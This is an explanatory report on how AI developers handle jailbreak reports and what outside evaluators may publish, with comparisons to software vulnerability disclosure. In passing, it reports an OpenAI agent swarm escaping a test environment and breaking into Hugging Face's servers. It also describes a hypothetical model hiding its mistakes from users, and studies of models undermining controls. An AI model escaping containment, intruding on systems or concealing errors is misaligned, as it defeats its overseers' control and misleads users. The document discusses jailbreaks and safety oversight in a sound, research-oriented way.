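Anthropic runs its bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks through the bounty company HackerOne. In 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Participants attacked unreleased classifiers. The round ended on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants into a successor programme for Claude Opus 4, which was also invitation-only. Anthropic said it limited entry so that it could give timely feedback.

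Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the programme's secrecy clause, which bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. A participant would therefore need Anthropic's permission to say that a jailbreak had existed and that Anthropic had fixed it.

The rules are much looser for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a separate HackerOne channel for such jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model on 30 June 2026, after a US government order had led the company to suspend the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak there without an NDA, publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports. It promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around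 the clock and said it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the company's rules for hacking and biology to outside pressure, because the government had just intervened over hacking but not over biology. The timing supports their explanation. But there is also a good reason for some of the difference, since software makers can patch the flaws that a jailbroken model finds, and pathogens have no equivalent fix. That justifies keeping the dangerous answers secret, but it is a much weaker reason for not disclosing that Anthropic fixed a jailbreak last spring.

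Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports by email. The terms of its ordinary security bounty, updated on 7 May 2026, put jailbreaks out of scope and give an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a different address. Both documents tell researchers to wait until they hear from Anthropic in writing before revealing a vulnerability, and both leave them free to report similar flaws to other companies. The disclosure policy urges people to send a separate report to each affected developer.

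It is unclear how much of this applies to jailbreaks, because both documents exclude them. Someone who emails one hasn't signed an NDA, but can't be sure that Anthropic's safe harbor protects them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that people outside the bounties have nowhere to disclose a weapons jailbreak safely. That seems too strong if it means that nobody will accept the report, but about right if it means that nobody promises to protect the sender.

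### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session from its bounty criteria and pointed to a separate channel for complaints about content. It kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, which offers up to $20,000 for attacks such as changing a victim's account or data. Google doesn't think a bounty is "the right format" for content problems, because bounties are mainly meant to bring in reports of security flaws and abuse (quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). It asks people to report content problems with the tools inside its products.

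Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google has also said fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about the time needed, that is a better reason to refuse payment for each jailbreak than to leave the reports unread.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two reporting tools inside the product. The thumbs-down button, with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", gave no receipt and no way to track the report. The form for reporting unlawful content carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool let them describe the method behind an answer, so a Google engineer could receive the dangerous text without learning how the user got it.

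An unaffiliated researcher can click the thumbs-down button without promising to keep quiet, but may already have broken Google's terms by running the test.

Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data, according to Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025). The same comparison listed no bounty of this kind at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still counted Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks from their bounties.

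SpaceXAI asks people to email jailbreaks to its safety team, in a security notice posted under its old name, xAI. It reserves its paid programme, worth up to $20,000 per flaw, for product security, and makes no promise about what happens to a jailbreak report. The notice was due to expire on 7 June 2026, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the same arrangement two months later. Barton-Cooper sent his universal jailbreak to the safety team's address in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

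Barton-Cooper could at least tell people about the jailbreak. He named the company and the month and described the kind of weapon involved, but did not disclose the method. A participant in either weapons bounty would have needed the developer's consent to publish the same account.

Other finders go to the press. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard told Axios that a jailbreak that had produced sexual and violent images in ChatGPT also worked on Grok, a rival product from SpaceXAI. Grok repeatedly refused when the reporter tried the prompt, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). SpaceXAI did not answer Axios' request for comment, though that does not show how its safety team treats reports.

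### An outside buyer

People who find a jailbreak can also sell it to an organisation that doesn't make the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty programme called 0DIN that covers widely used models from any developer. Under its terms of 2 October 2026, a researcher can first submit a short abstract and learn within three business days whether the flaw qualifies and roughly how much it would earn. Rewards range from $500 to $15,000. Jailbreaks start in the bands that pay up to $5,000, which is a tenth of OpenAI's reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

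The researcher must keep the details confidential for two weeks while 0DIN checks them. If the researcher and 0DIN then sign a contract, the confidentiality lasts until publication. 0DIN sends the affected developer an overview, and the developer can ask for the full report. If the flaw is in an application built on a model and the developer responds, 0DIN waits up to 120 days before publishing. Flaws in the model itself have no publication deadline, and 0DIN publishes them when it decides, at its sole discretion, that they no longer materially affect mainstream models.

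This still sets no time limit, so a jailbreak that nobody manages to fix could stay secret for years. The important difference is that the organisation deciding when to publish isn't the one the finding embarrasses.

The table compares the channels that accept jailbreak reports. Whoever runs a channel also judges the reports sent to it. Meta isn't in the table because its bounty program doesn't accept jailbreaks.

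| Channel | Who may enter | In scope | Payment | What stays secret, and until when | May the finder warn other developers or a government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $50,000, less for partial success | Prompts, answers, findings and communications; no published end date | Apparently only with consent |
| Anthropic weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear help | Up to $25,000 in May 2025 | Every jailbreak, even after a fix, unless Anthropic consents | Apparently only with consent |
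| Anthropic cyber channel | Anyone | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for hacking | None | The finding, until both sides agree the timing | Developers, yes; Anthropic says it will tell the government about significant ones |
| Anthropic email address | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | None promised | No NDA; the duty to wait for written word may apply | Anthropic encourages reports to other developers |
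| Google's in-product tools | Any user | Harmful answers | None | No NDA | No rule stated |
| SpaceXAI email address | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other model safety problems | None promised | No rule stated | No rule stated |
| 0DIN | Adults with no business ties to Mozilla or the affected company | Jailbreaks and other flaws in widely used models | $500 to $15,000 | The details, until 0DIN judges the flaw mitigated and publishes | 0DIN contacts the affected developer itself |

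The last column matters most when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose a biologist in OpenAI's programme finds a prompt that also works on Claude. The prompt is now confidential, so sending it to Anthropic might breach the NDA. If she had joined Anthropic's weapons bounty first, she would have the same problem in reverse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous, which is enough to stop a careful person who can't afford a lawyer. It would be safest for her to email Anthropic before signing anything with OpenAI, but she could only do that if she had already found the jailbreak.

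Telling a government is no easier, because the American protections for people who report to officials mostly depend on a suspected violation of law.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

OpenAI announces the target, which is now five answers from a single prompt, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that participants in both weapons bounties submit their work without seeing the grading rubric. They argue that developers have a reason to rate findings as less severe, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers, and he has contacts that a lone researcher lacks. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper say that developers listen but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables for fixing them, and don't guarantee to act.

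Both men find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from looser terms. But their complaint about grading is hard to dismiss, because a participant who thinks the developer graded a finding too low can't show that finding to anyone else.

For cyber jailbreaks there is now a draft public scale, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It adds up four scores:

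- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at 0. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have mattered a great deal in December 2021, before scanners could detect it, but would rate 0 today. Graders may use their discretion to raise the final level but not to lower it.

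A finder who disagrees with a grade can point to the part that looks wrong. On the fourth score, however, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0, while one that is already public gets the maximum. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how it responds, so a confidential finding could rank below the same finding posted on social media. That ranking is right as a measure of immediate danger, but it also gives an impatient finder a reason to publish.

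### Does fear of being sued keep developers quiet?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that SpaceXAI's silence may reflect concern about legal liability, not just a small or disorganised safety team. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. A person suing for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a file showing that it knew about a jailbreak and left it open would help prove that. On this argument, a developer reduces its legal risk by not acknowledging the report.

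SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, has been cited as evidence that developers worry about liability. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 but backed away from it after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start.

Fear of liability is a plausible motive, but it doesn't fit the behaviour especially well. OpenAI supported the bill, yet it pays people to send it jailbreaks, and each submission creates a record. Ignoring a report doesn't remove the evidence that it was sent, either. Barton-Cooper has an automated reply showing that his report arrived, and a company that read such a report and fixed the problem would surely look better in court than one that left it unread. Fear of liability would better explain why a company offers no reporting address at all. When a company offers an address but doesn't answer, a neglected inbox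 is at least as likely an explanation, and no developer has given liability as its reason.

If developers won't engage with unsolicited reports, whatever their motive, finders who want an answer have to apply to a bounty, which for weapons jailbreaks means signing an NDA. The NDA wouldn't stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its records, but it makes a possible claimant less likely to learn that those records exist.

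### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Nobody in this argument wants people to post a working biological jailbreak before the developer can respond. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to find the serious ones before criminals do. The bounty is part of that effort. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic also describes paying contractors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. If a bounty participant published a jailbreak early, the company would lose the head start over criminals that it had paid for.

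Secrecy after a fix is harder to defend, but developers still have a reasonable argument for it. Fixes are often narrow. After one reported jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked that specific technique in over 99% of cases, but someone with the full prompt might work out a variation or try the prompt on another company's model. The bounty questions also lose their value as a test once people can read them. These are good reasons to withhold prompts and answers for a long time, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave would themselves let NDAs cover both.

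They object to the rest of the secrecy. They write that the older practice in software security was coordinated disclosure with an embargo of a few months, during which the finder could still warn other affected parties privately. Anthropic follows something close to this when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch, unless there is a compelling security reason to wait. A jailbreak may well need longer than a software bug, but Anthropic's clause for weapons jailbreaks sets no time limit on secrecy.

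The critics also think strict terms drive good people away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 round, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work, and one said the subject interested them but the NDA was a lot to ask. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that many jailbreakers simply publish on X. We can't tell from a few forum comments how many capable people stay out. OpenAI doubled its reward less than three months later without saying why. It may have been short of applicants or successful jailbreaks, or it may have had another reason.

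Anthropic has itself written, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, that a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there were no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it. This is another reason to pay well, but it doesn't obviously support requiring permanent silence, since an NDA is unlikely to deter someone willing to sell to criminals.

On balance, the critics have the better argument about nearly everything the clauses cover except the working attack and the dangerous answers, where the developers' argument is stronger. An attacker gains little from reading that somebody broke a model in March and that the company took six weeks to fix it, but customers and officials would learn a good deal. They now depend on the developer for this information, and the developer can choose which results to mention. If it announced that its safeguards had held up well in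 a bounty, a participant who had broken them would need its permission to disagree publicly.

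## What may evaluators with private access publish?

Participants in the weapons bounties need the developer's consent to disclose almost anything they find. Evaluators who tested models before release once worked under much the same rule. By November 2026, several of them had gained the right to publish their own conclusions and to say when a developer had removed something. Developers still decide how much of the underlying evidence the public sees.

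### From NDAs to company review

METR (formerly ARC Evals), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has said that all its early work with developers was under non-disclosure agreements and that it didn't have enough access to evaluate the models properly. It also didn't want people to believe that it officially oversaw every developer and would tell them about anything really concerning. An evaluator that has agreed to keep its findings confidential will stay silent whether a model is dangerous or safe, so its silence is not evidence that the model is safe.

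Some evaluators soon began to publish under their own names. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined OpenAI's o1 model before its public release. According to Apollo's *18-month update* (2024), it then released a paper with detailed explanations and additional results alongside OpenAI's system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model. This doesn't show whether Apollo could have published if OpenAI had objected.

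OpenAI described its rules more fully in 2025, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The survey asked which publication arrangements applied to outside evaluators, and OpenAI selected four:

- Evaluators may publish without approval, but only if they ran their tests independently on the released model.
- Evaluators who want to write about the specifics of testing before release may do so after OpenAI's review, because those results are under NDA or need prior approval.
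- OpenAI publishes agreed excerpts from the evaluator's report, and it has "the final say" on what goes into a system card.
- In some cases OpenAI writes its own summary, which it shows to the evaluator before publication.

The first of these is a small concession, since an outsider can test a released model without a private agreement. OpenAI did not select the option of promising in advance to reproduce an evaluator's report unredacted.

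METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 is one example of what such a review removed. When a reader asked about the redactions, METR's Lucas Sato listed details of an "assurance checklist", some context about an interim report to OpenAI, and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said none of this changed METR's conclusions or tone, though readers had to take his word that the missing reasoning was unimportant. He thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR had not intended as formal oversight.

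METR and Anthropic developed a different kind of report, in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its own models and METR publishes a critique. For the first critique, METR (2025) had access to internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had influenced a conclusion. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. So by early 2026, an outside evaluator could compare the redacted and unredacted versions of a developer's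 report and comment publicly on the difference.

### A report that no company could approve

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it a good deal about how they used and monitored AI internally. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the report itself. METR calls this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit certain reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft one week before publication as a courtesy.

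METR also disclosed that any company could withdraw from the pilot without public notice until it had approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and several interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

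Besides its contracts, METR was restrained by its dependence on good relationships with the companies, which it says influenced the pilot's design and its decisions about which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Such cuts are ordinary editing, but an evaluator that didn't need another invitation might have made fewer of them. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before its August 2026 funding update, but money does not get it access to unreleased models.

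### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

The next round of agreements followed an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Anthropic then pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

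Anthropic's arrangement came first. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can require narrow redactions.

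A redaction right can work as a veto if it is broad enough, so a lot depends on what "narrow" means. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The second reason is awkward for evaluators, because evidence about whether a company trains its models safely is often information about training. An early test was METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

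METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so most of its power is the ability to publish. Anthropic compares the METR team to bank examiners who work inside a bank, which describes the team's access well but is misleading about publication. American bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes, and the law generally keeps their findings about a particular bank confidential.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. A developer has good reason to handle biology findings more cautiously. But these limits mean the strongest publication right in Anthropic's programme probably doesn't cover the tests most likely to produce a jailbreak for biological weapons.

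### OpenAI's terms of November 2026

In September, OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before findings were published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The announcement also contains protocols for resolving disputes and for confirming what employees say.

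Two of the assessors published their own accounts of the terms. The table sets these beside METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it may publish | What the developer can keep out | What it may say about the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its own risk assessments, with no veto | Certain sensitive information, through narrow redactions | METR has said publicly that redactions removed important evidence |
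| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and unconfirmed employee statements | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | One report, on released models only | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

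Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies the devices. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any requests for further access. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.

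Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this wording gives OpenAI grounds to ask for nearly any cut. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce does not list this limit among its own terms. A company can usually find another reason for a cut, but Apollo could at least cite the rule when objecting to one.

If Transluce objects to a redaction, it first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but the procedure includes no arbitrator from outside OpenAI's own structure.

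The committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal-only models. The public will learn only about models already on sale. The older NDAs did not distinguish between these two audiences. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its supervisors, the committee could act, but the public would not know that it had been asked to. OpenAI has a real interest in hiding an unannounced model's abilities from competitors, but the risks to its own systems come from the models it uses internally, which are often its strongest. METR's four-company report shows that evaluators can publish something about such models without helping competitors much.

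Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which a team of six worked inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. One of Apollo's two reports will deal partly with internal deployment, so OpenAI apparently hasn't placed Apollo under the same form of ban as Transluce.

METR will study misaligned behaviour (actions that a developer did not intend) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities there. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down when OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion, and Mowshowitz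 counts this in favour of Goodfire's motives.

OpenAI's critics say the programme is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complaining that none of the assessors can read staff's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

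### When employees talk to evaluators

Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week during training. The engineer may have misremembered, or may know about only one of several tools, so Apollo has good reason to check the claim before publishing it. Apollo could ask for the logs, but if it can't get access to them, it depends on OpenAI to confirm a claim that embarrasses OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo could report that OpenAI would not attest to something an employee said, but presumably not what the employee said.

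Evaluators may also hear less from employees. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, which helps if they know whom to ask for. But an employee who fears for their job still can't discuss a concern about the company with Apollo without OpenAI knowing about the conversation.

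### Three dismissals at OpenAI

That fear stemmed from recent firings at OpenAI. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). A week later the three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, disputing the company's reasons.

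Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. ABC News reports that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

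According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust but did not say publicly what information they had shared. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can assign an employee to work with METR and still forbid them to pass on certain documents. The public can't judge whether that happened here without knowing what the researchers shared and which rule they broke. OpenAI is unlikely to publish either, because of the same confidentiality rules that led to the dispute.

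Dent reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (2026) that the researchers also said the dismissals might have a "chilling" effect on colleagues. This concern is understandable because neither California's SB 53 nor the federal trade-secret immunity protects employees for what they tell an outside evaluator, even one the company invited in. An employee who tells an embedded evaluator too much therefore has less legal protection than one who goes to the government.

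The November agreements at least give employees clearer rules. A worker at OpenAI can now find out whether they are on an approved list before they speak, but OpenAI writes that list.

### The right to say what is missing

An evaluator that can't publish its evidence can at least tell readers that the evidence exists and that its absence matters. Apollo Research calls the right to do this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of its agreement. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions of its work, the questions it could not assess, and how redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

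The right is valuable because it gives a developer less to gain by refusing an evaluator's request for records. Under the older NDAs, readers would never know that the evaluator had asked. Now the evaluator can report the refusal. A developer may still prefer a vague note about missing records to handing them over, especially if the records are very damaging.

Apollo has already used the right. In early December, with most of the pilot still ahead, it said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the work. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Researchers at Nightingale raised the same concern. Because Apollo disclosed the limits, readers of its reports will at least know not to mistake an inconclusive result for a clean one.

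In such a statement, an evaluator can say that a redaction weakened its case, but usually can't say what the missing passage showed. Readers also depend on the evaluator's judgement about what is worth mentioning. METR admitted in its four-company report that its test for relevance was subjective, and it had business reasons for not complaining too often. Two evaluators could describe the same redactions differently, one as a serious obstacle and the other as a routine precaution.

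A common standard could reduce that problem. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If several evaluators report their conditions against the same standard, readers can compare a six-week pilot at one company with a longer one at another and see who had better access. Evaluators would also find it harder to leave out an embarrassing restriction, because readers would notice the missing entry.

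AEF-1 can't make a developer grant access. An evaluator could meet every disclosure requirement while reporting that it had seen very little. AEF-1's value will depend on whether customers and governments learn to give less weight to conclusions reached under poor conditions, and so far only a few specialists read these disclosures.

### What happens to transcripts and chains of thought

The 2026 terms let evaluators read far more transcripts than before, but what they can publish from them has changed little. Transluce gets many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and raw chains of thought from the models it examines. METR gets records of what a model did during training. Any extract of raw reasoning is non-public information, so OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove it. Such a request is realistic, since METR had to cut longer extracts of reasoning, among other material, from its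 GPT-5 report.

Suppose Birch, the invented testing firm, is now embedded at Alder on Transluce's terms and reads 2,000 transcripts from a released model. In 14 of them, the chain of thought shows the model deciding to hide a mistake from its user. Birch can report the number and describe the pattern. It can also quote a telling sentence if Alder doesn't ask for its removal. It probably can't publish all 14 transcripts, and it certainly can't publish all 2,000 so that others can look for cases it missed. If the model is for internal use only, the public doesn't learn how many cases Birch found.

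Birch may not have a copy of the transcripts to publish anyway. OpenAI's assessors work in a secure environment at its offices, and at least Transluce uses devices that OpenAI supplies. The transcripts presumably stay there when the pilot ends. Transluce has promised the Safety and Security Committee its complete findings, which are different from the transcripts they are based on.

When evaluators test remotely, zero-data retention can keep OpenAI from storing their transcripts, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that this was not always possible for new models before release.

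Keeping transcripts on the developer's premises improves security, because storing them on an evaluator's systems gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it only by codename. METR has still had two security incidents. In a notice of 31 August 2026, it said attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public systems, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

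These precautions explain why an evaluator shouldn't keep everything on its own laptops, but they give less reason to leave a harmless extract out of a published report. A chain of thought in which a model considers cheating on a coding test contains no instructions for making a weapon. The usual objections to publishing it are commercial, because competitors could learn how the model reasons or use the text to train their own. Those objections are much stronger for thousands of transcripts than for twenty lines, but the current terms treat both as non-public information.

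### What government institutes publish

Government institutes have had early access for longer than the embedded evaluators. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the American institute tested its o3 model for cyber and biological abilities, and that the British institute tested those along with chemistry, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI said it reports such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and it has the final say over those cards.

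The institutes can publish separately too, and their practice has varied. In February 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it would publish a selection of its results and hold back proprietary, sensitive and national security information. That May, it published results for five unnamed models and said all were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. In November 2024, the British and American institutes named the model they had tested in a joint report. It was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about a month earlier. They reported that jailbreaks had routinely got past the safeguards they tested.

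That report is a useful precedent because two governments told the public that a named company's safeguards had failed without revealing a working attack. Neither institute does this routinely for every model, and the UK institute's later trends report gave combined results.

CAISI, the American institute's successor, has been blunter about Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needed no private access and did not risk losing the company's cooperation by publishing. It also had a national interest in the result. The comparison may be accurate, but the public gets harsher and more specific reports on companies without a government testing agreement than on companies with one.

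Institutes can also use coordinated vulnerability disclosure for security flaws in models already in use. CAISI did this in 2025 with weaknesses in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, and both organizations later described the episode publicly in general terms.

Anyone can ask for more under freedom-of-information law, because both institutes belong to government departments, but the exemptions are wide. In the UK, officials can refuse a request to protect commercial interests or national security if they judge that these outweigh the public interest in disclosure. In the US, one exemption covers confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that this exemption applies at least where a company keeps the information private and supplied it under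 an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality promise in a testing agreement would therefore help CAISI refuse a request.

Transcripts from CAISI's own tests are a harder case. The agency wrote the prompts and ran the model itself, so it probably did not obtain the whole record from the developer. A court might order the release of the parts that reveal nothing private about the model, or it might decide that an unreleased model's answers are the developer's information wherever they appear. If the transcripts were classified on national security grounds, the court could rule on that basis without deciding whose information they are.

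## How did software security settle its dispute over disclosure?

People who find a flaw in somebody else's software now mostly follow coordinated disclosure, giving the maker a limited time to release a fix before they publish. Security researchers and software companies argued for more than a decade before settling on this compromise. Some wanted to keep flaws secret until the maker had dealt with them, however long that took, and others wanted to publish everything immediately.

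### From secrecy to a 45-day deadline

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted a large part of the early internet. The US military's research agency then had Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT/CC passed the reports of flaws it received to the software's makers, without setting them a deadline, and warned the public later, usually once patches existed.

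Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, took the opposite approach, known as full disclosure. An article from USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, describes it as an open forum for "no-holds-barred discussion" of vulnerabilities. Its members also argued about CERT/CC. Vixie (1994), an engineer who maintained widely used internet software, conceded that criminals were generally using a hole before CERT/CC heard of it, and that some vendors ignored its reports. But he thought it useful for vendors to learn of a bug before everybody else. In the same thread, Corey (1994) complained that CERT/CC's advisories often left him wondering what the bug was. People running a version of the software that no listed vendor supported couldn't tell whether they were at risk.

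Supporters of full disclosure mostly blamed the vendors. USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* calls the vendors' record "notoriously bad". In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, Weld Pond of L0pht, a hacker group known for publishing what it found, wrote that Microsoft and Lotus had recently taken no more than two weeks to fix the flaws he reported. Researchers who did not plan to go public told him that vendors treated them very differently. He concluded that it made sense to tell the vendor first, but this worked for him partly because vendors knew he might publish.

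Critics of full disclosure worried that attackers were also reading the published details of software flaws. "Full disclosure is creating armies and armies of script kiddies," the security expert Marcus Ranum told a conference in July 2000, according to ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, using a term for unskilled attackers who reuse other people's tools.

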